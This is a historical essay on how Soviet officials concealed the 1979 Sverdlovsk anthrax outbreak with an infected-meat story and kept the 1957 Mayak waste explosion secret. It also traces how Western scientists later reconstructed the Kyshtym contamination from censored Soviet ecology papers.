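Sources disagree about how much the army helped. In a memorandum from about 1980, published by the National Security Archive, the CIA reported that the Soviets had used military forces almost exclusively to deal with the outbreak, and took this as a sign of a weapons accident. Meselson and colleagues interviewed local doctors and families and found that military personnel took little or no part in the medical work. The CIA and Meselson's team may have been describing different activities, since American satellites had picked up what seemed to be roadblocks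 and decontamination trucks around Compound 19.

Even Boris Yeltsin, then the region's Communist Party chief, seems to have had trouble getting answers. An officer who was in the city told Alibek that Yeltsin went to the compound and demanded to be let in, but that guards refused on the defence minister's orders.

### What an earlier warning could have changed

Alibek and Handelman put the chance of surviving anthrax at almost 100% if doctors give high doses of penicillin before the bacteria release their toxin. Antibiotics work badly once the toxin has filled the body. Those who died in Sverdlovsk typically spent only a day or two in hospital. Many were probably past saving when they arrived, so a correct diagnosis at that point would have helped less than a warning to people who still felt well.

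The 1994 study gives the first day of illness for 50 of the people who died. Of these, 27 fell ill on 12 April or later, after at least ten days of infection without symptoms, when antibiotics might have stopped the disease. If the accounts are right, the compound's officers knew what had happened by 3 April, before anyone in the study is known to have fallen ill.

Doctors would also have known whom to treat if they had known the place and date of the release. Tetracycline went to the households of people already ill, but a patient's family was in danger only if it too had been downwind. The city could have offered antibiotics to everyone who had been in the affected area that day. The health service managed to vaccinate 47,000 people, so it could probably have reached most of this group.

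Patients who fell ill later survived more often. In the study, six of the ten people who fell ill in May survived, compared with four of the 50 known to have fallen ill in April. Treatment may have improved once doctors knew what to look for. The difference may also be partly due to gaps in the records, because the investigators had full hospital histories for five people treated in May and could have missed survivors from April.

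An honest warning would not have saved everyone. The usual estimate of the incubation period was two to six days, but the last patient in the study fell ill on 15 May, 43 days after the release. A general who had been there told Alibek that the army expected the crisis to end within days and could not understand why people kept dying. Doctors relying on the same estimate might have stopped antibiotics too soon.

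Alibek blames the later cases on the clean-up, which he thinks stirred the spores up again. Meselson and his colleagues disagree. Settled spores rarely infect people who breathe near them, and the number of new cases fell steadily from week to week, as expected if everyone had inhaled spores on the same day. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for many weeks before causing illness. The people who fell ill later therefore appear to have been infected on 2 April and never warned.

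### How many people died

The official list of the dead, compiled from KGB records, has 68 names. The Russian government used it to compensate the families. Meselson and colleagues removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added an unidentified man from the pathologists' notes, which gives 66 deaths. They also traced 11 survivors.

They checked the official list against graves and hospital records. In the part of the cemetery set aside for anthrax victims, they found 61 grave markers with names from the list and five with missing or illegible names. Hospital lists showed 48 deaths among patients screened for anthrax, and 46 of those people were on the official list.

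The number who fell ill is much less certain, because the 11 survivors are only those the investigators could find. Soviet doctors who visited the United States in 1988 reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. A 1991 note by a state adviser, held in the Meselson Archive, also lists 64 deaths but puts the number who fell ill at several hundred. The archive's English text is a machine translation that garbles some names, so the higher figure needs better support.

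Claims of a thousand deaths began with a Russian émigré publication in Frankfurt, which also reported the explosion that never happened. No victim list, cemetery or hospital record supports a number that large. At the ceramics factory, directly in the path of the spores, only 1 to 2% of the workers fell ill. In October 1979, American intelligence received a more realistic figure of 40 to 60 deaths, also from an émigré.

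A toll of around 100 is more plausible. Leitenberg mentions suspicions of roughly that number, and a scientist who worked at Compound 19 told Alibek that 105 people had died. If the official list leaves out some of the dead, they may well have lived in Compound 19. Five people on the list had lived there, but the investigators interviewed no one at the compound. Interviews at Compound 32 indicated that all of its dead were on the list.

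## How the accidents were hidden

Soviet officials mostly gave no explanation for the explosion at Mayak. They falsely blamed the Sverdlovsk outbreak on infected meat and defended that story for more than a decade. When officials say nothing, people will try to work out what happened, and some will guess right, but they have no official claim to check. A cover story can stop people from wondering, but it has to include dates, places and numbers that someone may later compare with the records.

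### The people nearby

The authorities could not hide the aftermath of the explosion from the villagers north-east of Mayak. Soldiers made them bury their crops and kill their livestock, and the authorities eventually evacuated and demolished more than 20 villages. Thomas Rabl writes in a 2012 article for the Environment & Society Portal that officials made no statement about these orders, but that everyone could tell there had been a major accident at the plant.

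Farmers knew too little to tell which fields were dangerous, or for how long. In early 1958 officials closed about 700 square kilometres of the most contaminated land to housing and farming, and police guarded it. Local people went on using part of it because they had too little clean pasture and hayfield elsewhere and no official information about the contamination. Strontium-90 passes from grass into cows' milk, so some of it probably ended up in their food.

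The state later turned the part of this zone nearest to Mayak into the East Ural Reserve, where only scientific observation is allowed. Strontium-90 levels in the ground there were 50 to 300 times the official limit for habitation. Scientists did real research in the reserve, but its name also gave the state an innocent reason to keep everyone else out.

According to Rabl, residents of the Chelyabinsk region noticed unusual bluish-violet colours in the sky late on the afternoon of the explosion, and in October 1957 the regional press speculated that these were polar lights, seen exceptionally far south. There may really have been an aurora that night, although the newspaper item looks like a cover story. Poollicht.be's *Top 50 geomagnetic storms of 1957* ranks that day, 29 September, seventh among the year's strongest magnetic storms, which bring auroras to lower latitudes. Observers at Zvenigorod,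 near Moscow and at about the same latitude as Chelyabinsk, saw 35 auroras with the naked eye between July 1957 and the end of 1959, according to Красовский (1961), *Некоторые результаты исследований полярных сияний и излучения ночного неба*, a Soviet review of aurora research.

An aurora is too faint to see in daylight, so it can't explain the colours people saw in the afternoon. But a journalist who didn't know about the explosion could have written about a real aurora that appeared later that evening, and Rabl does not claim that officials planted the item. The newspaper could not have printed the truth anyway. Russian Life's *Urals Nuclear Disaster* (2012) notes that Soviet media then could not even mention plane crashes.

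Zenova found that newspapers in Sverdlovsk first warned the public on 13 April 1979, four days after the first deaths at Hospital 20. They told readers that a hard winter had weakened the region's cattle and that anthrax infections were possible, but didn't mention that any person or animal was ill.

Soviet health officials later gave Meselson a daily count of patients during the outbreak. By that count, 61 people had gone to hospital before the first warning. The figures appear in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986), a memorandum on several days of talks with four of the doctors who had treated patients or investigated the outbreak. The memorandum also contains a very full version of the meat story.

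The doctors told Meselson that a wet summer in 1978 had left the region short of fodder, so the authorities let private owners buy a feed supplement made from slaughterhouse waste and grain. By their account, a meat plant at Aramil, about 15 kilometres from the centre of Sverdlovsk, failed to follow the rules for sterilising one 29-ton batch, and its workers moved the raw and the treated material in the same wheelbarrow. The batch went on sale on 25 March and had sold out by 29 March. The doctors said that sheep and cows that ate it caught anthrax, and that some owners slaughtered sick animals without a vet's approval and sold the meat at private markets in the south of the city.

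Officials acted as if this were true. They put up posters, handed out leaflets and had local radio stations warn people against privately sold meat. They set up roadblocks to keep uninspected meat out of the city. Workers killed about 300 street dogs and burned infected meat and feed in the open, along with about 30 buildings where people might have butchered infected animals.

The story was false about how people had caught the disease, but it named the right disease, so doctors could use the right drugs and a vaccine. The villagers near Mayak were not told what danger to protect themselves from.

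### Why the meat story held

Anthrax was native to the Sverdlovsk region, where Meselson recorded 156 known outbreaks among animals at 32 places between 1949 and 1978. A new outbreak in the spring of 1979 was therefore not unusual in itself, and a vet or a foreign specialist could look up the earlier ones.

Livestock really had died, too, and the doctors listed cases in eight villages and settlements, mostly among sheep. Meselson's team later concluded that the animals and the people had breathed the same air at nearly the same time, so the cloud from Compound 19 had caused the livestock deaths that supported the cover story. The doctors dated the first animal case to 29 March, four days before the spores escaped. If that date is right, the animal probably had ordinary anthrax; otherwise, someone may have changed the date so that the animals appeared to fall ill first.

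The laboratory results could also have been partly honest. The doctors said that bacteria from the feed, the meat and the victims were all the same strain. But the tests compared only the bacteria's outer capsule and how deadly they were to white mice, and two different strains might well have matched on both. A technician could have found anthrax in the meat and reported it truthfully, with no reason to suspect that the patients had inhaled theirs.

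The infected meat story also explained activity that nobody could have hidden. In a city as large as Sverdlovsk, people were bound to notice roadblocks, fires, disinfection teams and mass vaccination, all of which are sensible responses to infected meat. Most of the people doing this work did not have to be told to lie, since an inspector who seized a sheep carcass at a roadblock was doing an ordinary job. At Mayak, by contrast, officials said nothing, so the soldiers and the ruined crops went unexplained.

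The official version was probably more believable because it was embarrassing. It blamed a careless state meat plant, weak supervision by the veterinary service and illegal trade in meat. People expect governments to hide such failures, so a government that admits them may seem to be telling the whole truth.

The tainted meat explanation was weak in its details. Meselson noted that no two patients came from the same household, although families normally eat the same meat. About 30% of the patients worked at one ceramics factory. The doctors explained this by saying the factory had received 15 cattle carcasses on 8 April, at least one of them infected.

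Two thirds of the early patients were men, and the Soviet side explained this too. A CIA report from May 1988, included in the declassified collection *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), describes the Soviet explanation. It held that the man of the house always got the biggest portion of meat, and that drinking had given more men the stomach trouble that makes infection easier. Each explanation is possible on its own, but the Soviet side needed a new one for almost every fact about who had fallen ill.

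In 1980 Ivan Bezdenezhnykh and Vladimir Nikiforov, two of the doctors Meselson later met, published an article on the Sverdlovsk outbreak in a Soviet microbiology journal. Zenova looked it up ten years later and found that it described "isolated" human cases of skin and intestinal anthrax and did not mention the lungs. A pathologist told her that Hospital 40 alone had diagnosed anthrax in 42 autopsies.

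Many people in Sverdlovsk never believed the story. Zenova recalls early rumours about an old woman who had sold meat from a dead sheep or cow. These became less convincing once residents noticed that the patients came mainly from the district around Compound 19, where many of them knew bacteriologists worked. Other false explanations also circulated, including a gas explosion that had supposedly killed 100 people, which an American military intelligence report mentioned in October 1980. It is unclear whether officials or residents invented the explosion.

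The meat story was more widely believed among scientists abroad, who knew a lot about anthrax but could not visit the city. Even Zhores Medvedev, the émigré biochemist who had told the West about the Kyshtym explosion, asked in July 1980 whether a military accident had really spread the anthrax (Medvedev 1980, *Russian germ war fiasco*). Meselson found the meat story plausible for several years.

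### Workers and doctors

People who have seen the evidence are hard to convince of a false explanation, so in both cases officials needed them to keep quiet.

Mayak's permanent staff were bound by oaths of secrecy, but when they began to leave after the explosion, the plant's managers also spent 11 million rubles, Brown reports, on campaigns to convince residents that the closed city was safe. Guards turned contaminated vehicles away at the city's gates, and the managers banned soldiers and temporary clean-up workers from entering. Farmers a few kilometres away received neither the reassurance nor the protection.

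Most of the people who cleaned up the site did not live in the city. According to Russian Life, the army gave its young conscripts a steam bath and quickly sent them home to different parts of the Soviet Union. Nobody knows what illnesses they later had or how long they lived. Scattering them may have done more for secrecy than any threat, because a man who fell ill had no former comrades nearby to compare symptoms with, and his local doctor knew nothing about Mayak.

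The evidence that clean-up workers also signed special pledges is weak. Goble (2025), in *Soviet System Successfully Covered Up Third Largest Nuclear Accident in History*, reports that they had to sign 25-year non-disclosure agreements, but the post summarises a Russian article and names no one who signed. The claim is plausible, given the oaths that Mayak's own workers took, but the 25-year term needs a better source. Pledges of that length signed during the clean-up would have expired by 1984 at the latest, and the public silence lasted until 1989. If the pledges existed, something else must have kept people quiet after they expired, and the lack of any newspaper that would print their stories may have been enough.

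Because of secrecy, some of these workers lost money as well as medical care. *Elimination of the consequences of radiation accidents in the Urals* (Tolstikov and Bochkareva, 2016) examines more than 200 letters from people who had built nuclear plants in the region and helped to clean up after accidents. To get state benefits, they needed Mayak or a construction company to confirm that they had taken part, and these were the same organisations that had exposed them to radiation. Dose records are also incomplete. Василенко and colleagues report that some people, including some who were in the path of the radioactive cloud, have neither a measured nor a calculated dose on file.

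Mayak's doctors were already hiding diagnoses from their patients before the explosion. About 1,500 workers developed chronic radiation sickness, mostly because of high doses in the plant's first years. Сойфер and colleagues write that the authorities forbade anyone to tell these workers their diagnosis. The doctors recorded it in code in the medical records, and decades later researchers used those entries to count the cases.

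Meselson and his colleagues found that the KGB had confiscated hospital and public health records of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Zenova visited the home of one of the first women to die at Hospital 20, whose death certificate gave the cause as bacterial pneumonia. The family had refused to give the certificate to people who came for it. The certificate did not mention anthrax, but it could have shown that a patient had died of an unexplained lung illness before anyone warned the city about meat.

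The doctors were harder to mislead. One who sat on the emergency commission told Zenova that after the laboratory results came in, staff checked a map and the wind directions and saw that the patients all came from the same area. They could connect the outbreak with Compound 19 without any secret information. The doctor was amazed at how elegantly a professor from Moscow could talk at length without telling them anything.

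Local journalists also kept quiet, seemingly out of fear alone. Zenova was working at a Sverdlovsk newspaper when an American correspondent managed to get through by telephone. The staff gathered round the phone and stared at it in horror. When it rang again, one of them picked it up, put on an uneducated accent and said that nobody was there.

### Other parts of the Soviet state

The Mayak explosion was kept secret from the Soviet public much more than from the Soviet leadership, which had received the ministry's findings. Deseret News reports that the explosion was apparently widely known among Soviet scientists soon after it happened. The people who knew had no way to publish the information, and most of them probably had no part in running a waste store.

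In Sverdlovsk, officials deceived one another more actively. The CIA believed that the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and the health minister had visited the city, so at least one member of the top leadership must have known a good deal. Yeltsin, however, got a version of the cover story. He said in a 1992 interview, which Wampler and Blanton reprint, that the official conclusion had blamed a dog for carrying the disease.

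The KGB later admitted to Yeltsin that military work had caused the outbreak. According to Yeltsin, the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, then telephoned Ustinov and ordered him to scrap the production facilities. Yeltsin believed this had happened, but the military had moved the work to another region. When the interviewer asked why he had kept silent for so long, Yeltsin replied that nobody had asked him.

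Yeltsin had good reason to tell the story this way, since it makes him look like another victim of the army even though he was a powerful regional boss. The account is still unflattering. Andropov left the KGB in 1982, so if he was still its head when they spoke, Yeltsin had known the true cause for about ten years before making it public.

How much the health officials knew is less clear. Some of the people who worked on the outbreak in Sverdlovsk were sure that the meat story was nonsense. The doctors who presented it to foreigners may have known this too, or some of them may have persuaded themselves that it was true because of the dead sheep and the laboratory results.

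### Foreign governments

For almost twenty years, the Soviet government did not have to explain Kyshtym to anyone abroad, because the CIA kept what it knew to itself. When Medvedev wrote about the explosion in the West in 1976, Soviet representatives there actively rejected the reports, according to Сойфер and colleagues. This was a move from silence to denial, which was still simpler than inventing another cause because a denied accident needs no explanation.

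Denying the Sverdlovsk deaths outright would not have worked, because reports of them reached the West within months and the Biological Weapons Convention gave other governments grounds to ask questions. The United States did so in March 1980. Tass replied on 24 March with an article titled "A Germ of Lying", in which it attributed the deaths to a natural outbreak and accused the United States of trying to speed up the arms race and cast doubt on the treaty. Four days later the State Department told its Moscow embassy that it was not satisfied and wanted confidential talks between medical specialists.

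Moscow kept foreign investigators out of the city, but other foreigners had been there during the outbreak. The health ministry gave Meselson their names at his request. One was Donald Ellis, an American professor who had come with his family on a scientific exchange and worked in Sverdlovsk from mid-April to mid-May 1979. Ellis had noticed nothing extraordinary, which made the American version seem less likely. But he arrived two weeks after the release and worked at a physics and chemistry institute, so he could easily have missed an outbreak concentrated in one district.

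The Soviet side gave its fullest answers in 1986, to Meselson in Moscow, and in April 1988, when Soviet scientists toured Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Both times they reported 96 cases and 64 deaths. The breakdown Meselson recorded in Moscow lists 79 cases of intestinal anthrax, 64 of them fatal, and 17 cases of skin anthrax, some with signs of wider infection. It lists no cases of inhalation anthrax.

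Nikiforov showed Meselson 14 colour autopsy photographs of bleeding in the intestines and said that the inner surface of the lungs was undamaged in every case. The pictures may well have been genuine, but a selection of genuine pictures could still support a false diagnosis. Anthrax that enters through the lungs spreads in the blood and can cause bleeding in the gut, and it often does its worst damage in the space between the lungs rather than inside them.

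### The Kremlin debate

By 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness had made some old secrets much easier to admit. The government acknowledged the Mayak explosion that June. In December, officials met to discuss Sverdlovsk and chose to keep the cover story.

Soviet officials' internal papers survive because Vitaly Katayev, who worked for the Central Committee, collected them. Hoffman (2010) published translations through the National Security Archive in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. The first is a draft memorandum of 19 December 1989. It records the decision to go on blaming natural causes, but also includes a hint that the military compound might have been involved in the outbreak. Vladimir Pasechnik had defected to Britain less than two months earlier, and Soviet officials knew how much of the program he could reveal.

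On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution under which Moscow would tell the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and offer to exchange some information with the United States. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected five days later. He wrote that there had been no accident at the compound, and that an exchange with the Americans would contradict all the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons.

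The second part of Yazov's objection shows how repeating a cover story can make the truth harder to admit. After years of telling the meat story, Soviet officials could not admit the original accident without also revealing how long they had lied to foreign governments. Mayak's ministry had far fewer false statements to take back, and no treaty violation to hide.

The Foreign Ministry gave in the next day. Deputy Minister Viktor Karpov called the passage "unfortunate ambiguous wording", and it disappeared from the resolution. Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, still complained that Karpov should never have circulated the draft and had no right to disclose information about biological weapons, even to the 15 people inside the Soviet leadership who received it.

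The question came up again on 14 May, when the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow and said they had information about a large secret program. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent a letter about it to Gorbachev, who had asked for one, and to the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The letter gave a very selective history. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to each other and to their own president. It isn't clear how much Gorbachev had known before the letter, but after it he knew at least some of the details.

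Shevardnadze's part is better documented. Two days after Zaikov's letter, the American secretary of state, James Baker, handed Shevardnadze a paper on the program during a drive to a monastery outside Moscow. Baker recalled him saying he didn't think it could be true but would check. In late July, officials met twice in Zaikov's office to write Shevardnadze's reply, and his talking points for Baker on 1 August included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze wrote in his memoirs that Baker might have had some doubts about his honesty over an unpleasant story he did not intend to tell, and that lying was always unproductive.

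These papers are mostly about the weapons program as a whole. They do not show which leaders, if any, had heard about a missing filter or knew how the spores had escaped. But by 1990 the Sverdlovsk story was a small part of a much larger lie, and nobody could safely correct it on its own.

Yeltsin's admission in 1992 did not end the denials. In January 1993 The Spectator (1993) reported some signs that people in the program were disobeying the president's order to stop work. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior officer in the Defence Ministry's directorate for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, told a newspaper that Compound 19 had not caused the outbreak. In an interview that Wampler and Blanton quote, he suggested that spores might have come from the chimney of a brick factory where someone had burned infected cows. He had also run a computer analysis of the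 possible causes, in which sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute scored highest. He added that nobody on the base had fallen ill, although the government's own list of the dead includes five people who had lived there.

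## How Kyshtym was worked out from Soviet ecology papers

Reports of an accident in the Soviet nuclear program reached the West within seven months of the explosion at Mayak, but nobody could tell what they referred to. In April 1958 the Danish newspaper Berlingske Tidende wrote that a "catastrophic accident" had made the Soviet Union break off its nuclear weapons tests. In 1959 an Austrian newspaper reported a serious accident at a Soviet atomic plant, and a 1962 review of nuclear incidents mentioned an unconfirmed reactor accident. One report concerned weapons tests, another a plant and the third a reactor, so a reader in 1962 would have had little reason to connect them. *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) later collected these reports.

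The émigré biochemist Zhores Medvedev revived the story in *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), an article in the British magazine New Scientist about scientists who had defied the Soviet leadership. It gave the explosion only a few paragraphs. In this account, the nuclear industry had for years buried reactor waste in shallow ground near the Urals town of Blagoveshensk. In 1958 the waste overheated and erupted like a volcano, strong winds carried the dust for hundreds of miles, and hundreds of people died. The disaster frightened nuclear physicists into supporting the geneticists, whose field the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had suppressed with political backing. Biologists then set up research stations at the edge of the contaminated land, and their work later gave Medvedev his best evidence.

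Sir John Hill, who chaired the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as "science fiction". American officials were more polite but also doubtful. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, a file compiled by its staff in June 1978, reproduces two of their memoranda. In December 1976 CIA photo analysts searched for a waste burial site near Blagoveshensk and found none. Two months later W. K. Benson of the Energy Research and Development Administration, which then ran the American weapons plants, wrote that the agency knew of no Soviet atomic installation near the town. Benson allowed that Medvedev might be unsure of the location, and Medvedev had in fact named a town more than 300 kilometres too far west.

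### A dead zone beside the road

Support came within weeks from Lev Tumerman, who had headed a biophysics laboratory in Moscow before emigrating to Israel in 1972. In letters to the Jerusalem Post and The Times of London, Tumerman described a drive between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk in 1960 (some later accounts give 1961). About 100 kilometres from Sverdlovsk, a sign told drivers to cover the next 20 or 30 kilometres at top speed without stopping. Tumerman saw no villages, herds or crops on either side, only the chimneys of ruined houses.

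When Soran and Stillman wrote to Tumerman, he carefully separated what he had seen from what he had heard. He had seen a closed area of at least 100 to 150 square kilometres. People in the region had told him it was closed because of fallout from a big explosion at a military plant near Kyshtym, and that perhaps hundreds of people had died or been hurt. Nobody could tell him what had exploded. His account is therefore strong evidence of the evacuation but weak evidence of its cause, since officials can have other reasons to empty villages.

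In November 1977 the same drive reappeared as if it were new evidence in NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a news agency story that quoted a description of the empty road as something the CIA had written that March. The CIA report is a first-person account by an unnamed traveller, who recalls that he wanted to stop for a drink of water but the driver refused. Tumerman told the same anecdote to Stanley Auerbach, an American ecologist who interviewed him in Israel, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979), the transcript of a public briefing. The traveller was almost certainly Tumerman, so the CIA report did not add a second witness.

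### What the censors left in

Medvedev published stronger evidence in a second New Scientist article in June 1977. It rested on his guess that if an accident had contaminated a large area of the Urals, Soviet ecologists would have studied it and wanted to publish their results. Ecologists who study how radioactive substances move through soil, water and animals rarely have such an area to work in, because creating one deliberately would be unethical. A censor could remove the location and the cause from a paper, but the paper would have been worthless without its measurements and species lists.

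The papers were in ordinary Soviet journals. Medvedev visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in October 1977, and a group there under Auerbach set out to check his work. They found at least 115 papers, published over about ten years. Auerbach told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in May 1979 that none of the papers explained how the ground had become radioactive. The papers described the area only as "experimentally contaminated" or as having received a single treatment.

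The size of the study areas made a deliberate experiment unlikely. F. Ya. Rovinskii had worked on two contaminated lakes of 4.5 and 11.3 square kilometres, and A. I. Il'enko on a third, which Medvedev put at 10 to 20. Other researchers had collected 21 deer from contaminated land. Deer range widely, and the 21 were presumably only part of a herd, so Medvedev estimated that the land covered at least 260 square kilometres. The Oak Ridge group's calculations agreed reasonably well with these estimates. The group noted that the true areas might be about a tenth as large if the researchers had caught every fish and shot every deer. Even so, its lowest estimate of the total was 25 square kilometres, far more than any known site that scientists had contaminated on purpose.

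The radioactivity was also too high for an experiment. A researcher tracing strontium-90 from grass into mice needs only enough to detect, but Soviet researchers reported up to 3.4 millicuries per square metre, tens of thousands of times the level left by fallout from weapons tests. Doses that high begin to harm the animals, which spoils a study of how they take up strontium. In one plot 100 metres square, the strontium was spread almost at random, a pattern that a careful experimenter would be unlikely to choose.

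Medvedev and the Oak Ridge group identified the location by comparing the species, soils and lakes in the papers with Soviet descriptions of the country's natural regions. Auerbach said that only one area in Russia had this combination, and it was in Chelyabinsk province. One author also named Chelyabinsk as the source of the specimens, a detail that a censor had apparently missed. The Oak Ridge group wanted more references of that kind before they would draw a boundary.

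The timing of the studies fitted contamination in 1957 or 1958. The Oak Ridge group allowed 12 to 13 years between the contamination and Il'enko's lake studies of 1969 and 1970, and 9 to 12 years for the studies on land. Auerbach also estimated that it would take three to five years to publish research from a new site, and the papers began to appear in the 1960s. This evidence is weaker than the match of species, because a date a year or two earlier or later would have fitted nearly as well.

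### One lake, worked through

Il'enko's lake shows how much Medvedev could infer from a censored paper, and where his method went wrong. Il'enko did not say where the lake was, but reported catching more than a quarter of a tonne of pike there in seven months of 1970, including three fish that weighed 10 to 12 kilograms each. Pike eat other fish, so a lake needs a lot of smaller life to support so many large ones. From this, Medvedev estimated that the lake covered 10 to 20 square kilometres.

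Il'enko also gave the radioactivity of the water, 0.2 microcuries of strontium-90 per litre. With the area, that is enough for a rough total. If the lake covered 15 square kilometres and had an average depth of 5 metres (an assumption made here only for illustration), then:

- 15 million m² × 5 m = 75 million m³, or 75 billion litres
- 75 billion litres × 0.2 microcuries = 15,000 curies of strontium-90 in the water

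Most of a lake's strontium is in its mud and living things rather than its water. The Oak Ridge group thought the whole lake might contain 20 times as much as the water, and put the total between 100,000 and 1 million curies. Medvedev used a factor of about 1,000. He also treated the lake as closed and assumed that its strontium had drained in from the surrounding land, which led him to estimate a billion curies for the drainage basin.

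That figure, a billion curies of strontium-90, was impossible. Spread over a basin 10 to 100 times as large as the lake, it would come to between 1 and 10 curies per square metre, at least a thousand times what Soviet researchers had typically measured on land. It was also more strontium-90 than the waste tanks at Hanford, the main American plutonium plant, in Washington state, held after decades of production. The Oak Ridge group calculated that all the reactors in the world could not have made so much by 1958. Il'enko's lake also appeared to have an outlet, so strontium would have been leaving it as well as entering.

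Medvedev had no training in radioecology or nuclear engineering, as the Oak Ridge group pointed out. But the error affected only the estimated amount of strontium. Medvedev inferred the size of the lake from the pike using biology, which he knew well, and that inference held up.

### The missing caesium

The Oak Ridge group was able to learn more from the isotopes. When uranium or plutonium atoms split in a reactor, they produce strontium-90 and caesium-137 with nearly equal radioactivity. Both have half-lives of about 30 years, so the ratio of their radioactivity stays close to 1 to 1 for decades. The Soviet land studies reported 0.6 to 3.4 millicuries of strontium per square metre but only 4 to 8 microcuries of caesium, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. In Il'enko's lake the ratio was 8 to 1.

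A nuclear bomb or a burning reactor would have scattered both strontium and caesium. The caesium must have been separated from the strontium before the accident, which suggested a chemical plant that handled spent fuel. Auerbach proposed two explanations. Caesium evaporates at about 400 °C, so a hot stage in the process might have driven it off. Or the plant might have extracted it on purpose, since Soviet scientists were interested in using caesium's gamma rays to sterilise food.

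Cerium-144 indicated the age of the waste. It has a half-life of about 285 days, so it decays much faster than strontium. In the Oak Ridge group's table for typical reactor waste, the ratio of cerium to strontium is 14 to 1 after 350 days and 9.6 to 1 after 500. The ratio at the start of one of the Soviet lake studies was 10 to 1, so the waste was roughly 16 months old when it entered the water. This suggested that the waste was much fresher than Medvedev's account implied and probably came from a working plant's own store. He had described a burial ground that the industry had been filling for years.

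In the spring of 1979 the group still would not commit to a cause. It listed several ways such waste could have exploded, including steam pressure, hydrogen, flammable solvents and the detonation of nitrate waste in a storage tank. It also accepted that years of careless discharge into the rivers might account for everything, but only if one ignored what Tumerman and some of the CIA's informants had said.

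The search then widened to more than 150 Soviet papers. *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1979), a laboratory report, presented the results that December, and the three scientists published their conclusions in the journal Science in July 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'* quotes them at length. They now held that a major airborne release had occurred within 50 kilometres of the town of Kasli, a little north of Kyshtym, in the winter of 1957 to 1958. In their view, the most likely cause was a chemical explosion of high-level waste from a military plutonium plant. They thought the release had heavily contaminated 25 to 100 square kilometres, and that the area with contamination clearly above normal fallout levels might exceed 1,000 square kilometres.

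It is unclear whether the group worked only from open literature. At the 1979 briefing, Commissioner John Ahearne asked Auerbach whether he had seen classified intelligence about the event. Auerbach replied that this was a very difficult question for him to address. The published argument doesn't depend on classified information, since a reader with a library and enough Russian could repeat every step. But the group may have known from classified information that the effort was worthwhile.

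Medical papers were much less useful than ecological ones. *Search of the Russian scientific literature*, a study from Vanderbilt University, looked for the accident's victims in Soviet medical journals, underground writings and interviews, but found only ordinary radiation overdoses from work or medical treatment. The researchers concluded that the Soviet authorities had classified the data on mass casualties. Secrecy was part of the explanation, as Mayak's coded diagnoses show. But doctors who examined the nearest villagers found no acute radiation sickness, so another reason may be that the hundreds of dying patients in Medvedev's story never existed.

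### The Los Alamos case against an explosion

Scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, were not persuaded. In 1979 Danny Stillman and several colleagues sent Science a letter headed "Are Portions of the Urals Really Contaminated?" By the time Stillman and Diane Soran wrote their 1982 report for the U.S. Department of Energy, they agreed that the land east of Kyshtym was contaminated, but denied that a nuclear waste accident had caused it. They thought the Soviet plant had slowly contaminated its surroundings through carelessness.

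Soran and Stillman's best argument concerned the Techa River. Hanford's reactors took cooling water from the Columbia and returned it after a few hours in a holding basin, and Soran and Stillman supposed that the Soviet designers had copied this arrangement on the Techa. The Columbia carries an average of 121,000 cubic feet of water a second past Hanford, and they estimated the Techa's flow at 95 to 130. The same fuel leak would therefore have contaminated the Techa about a thousand times more strongly than the Columbia. They also had a CIA informant's report that the Techa was highly radioactive by 1954.

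Soran and Stillman also compared a map based on Soviet surveys from 1936 to 1941 with one from 1973. On the later map, dams and canals cut off the lake beside the plant from its old inflow, and two large reservoirs covered places where villages had stood. Construction on that scale points to a serious water problem. They argued that officials would have had to move the farmers along the river and burn their houses to stop them from going back. If so, Tumerman could have seen razed villages even if there had been no explosion.

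They thought ten years of acid rain from the plant's chimney could have produced the dead landscape that Tumerman described. Informants said that the chimney was 150 metres high, gave off yellowish smoke day and night for years, and had killed grass and trees for 15 to 20 kilometres around. Dissolving reactor fuel in nitric acid gives off nitrogen oxides, which form acid again in damp air.

Lastly, they suggested that the plant had kept liquid waste in an open pond on a dry lake bed. The pond would have dried out, and spring gusts of up to 100 kilometres an hour would have carried off the radioactive clay. This was a reasonable guess, because the Oak Ridge group had found that Soviet planners once considered open reservoirs for high-level waste. The group had also found that in one field test the Soviets dammed a 3-kilometre gully and poured waste into it for years before anyone noticed the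 leaks.

However, Soran and Stillman did not explain why the land studies found a hundred times more strontium than caesium. Leaking fuel puts both into cooling water, and both form soluble salts, as they noted, so under their theory a drying pond should have concentrated the two together.

Soran and Stillman also relied heavily on a doubtful witness. A former resident of the region remembered that after a great explosion in April 1960, red dust made leaves curl up and fall, and hospital patients had peeling skin. The dust fell about 130 kilometres south of Kasli, and the Oak Ridge group doubted that it had anything to do with the main accident. Soran and Stillman used the account to support their drying-pond explanation, and to account for the peeling skin they added that the pond might have exploded. They thus ruled out an explosion of nuclear waste in their report's summary but described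 one as possible a few pages later.

### What the Soviet figures settled

In 1978 an American nuclear safety delegation raised the reports in the Soviet Union and showed its hosts a New York Times article. The hosts replied that they knew of no such accident and dealt only with peaceful power stations. Outsiders could compare the theories with the plant's own information only after the Soviet admission of June 1989 and the fuller account that followed.

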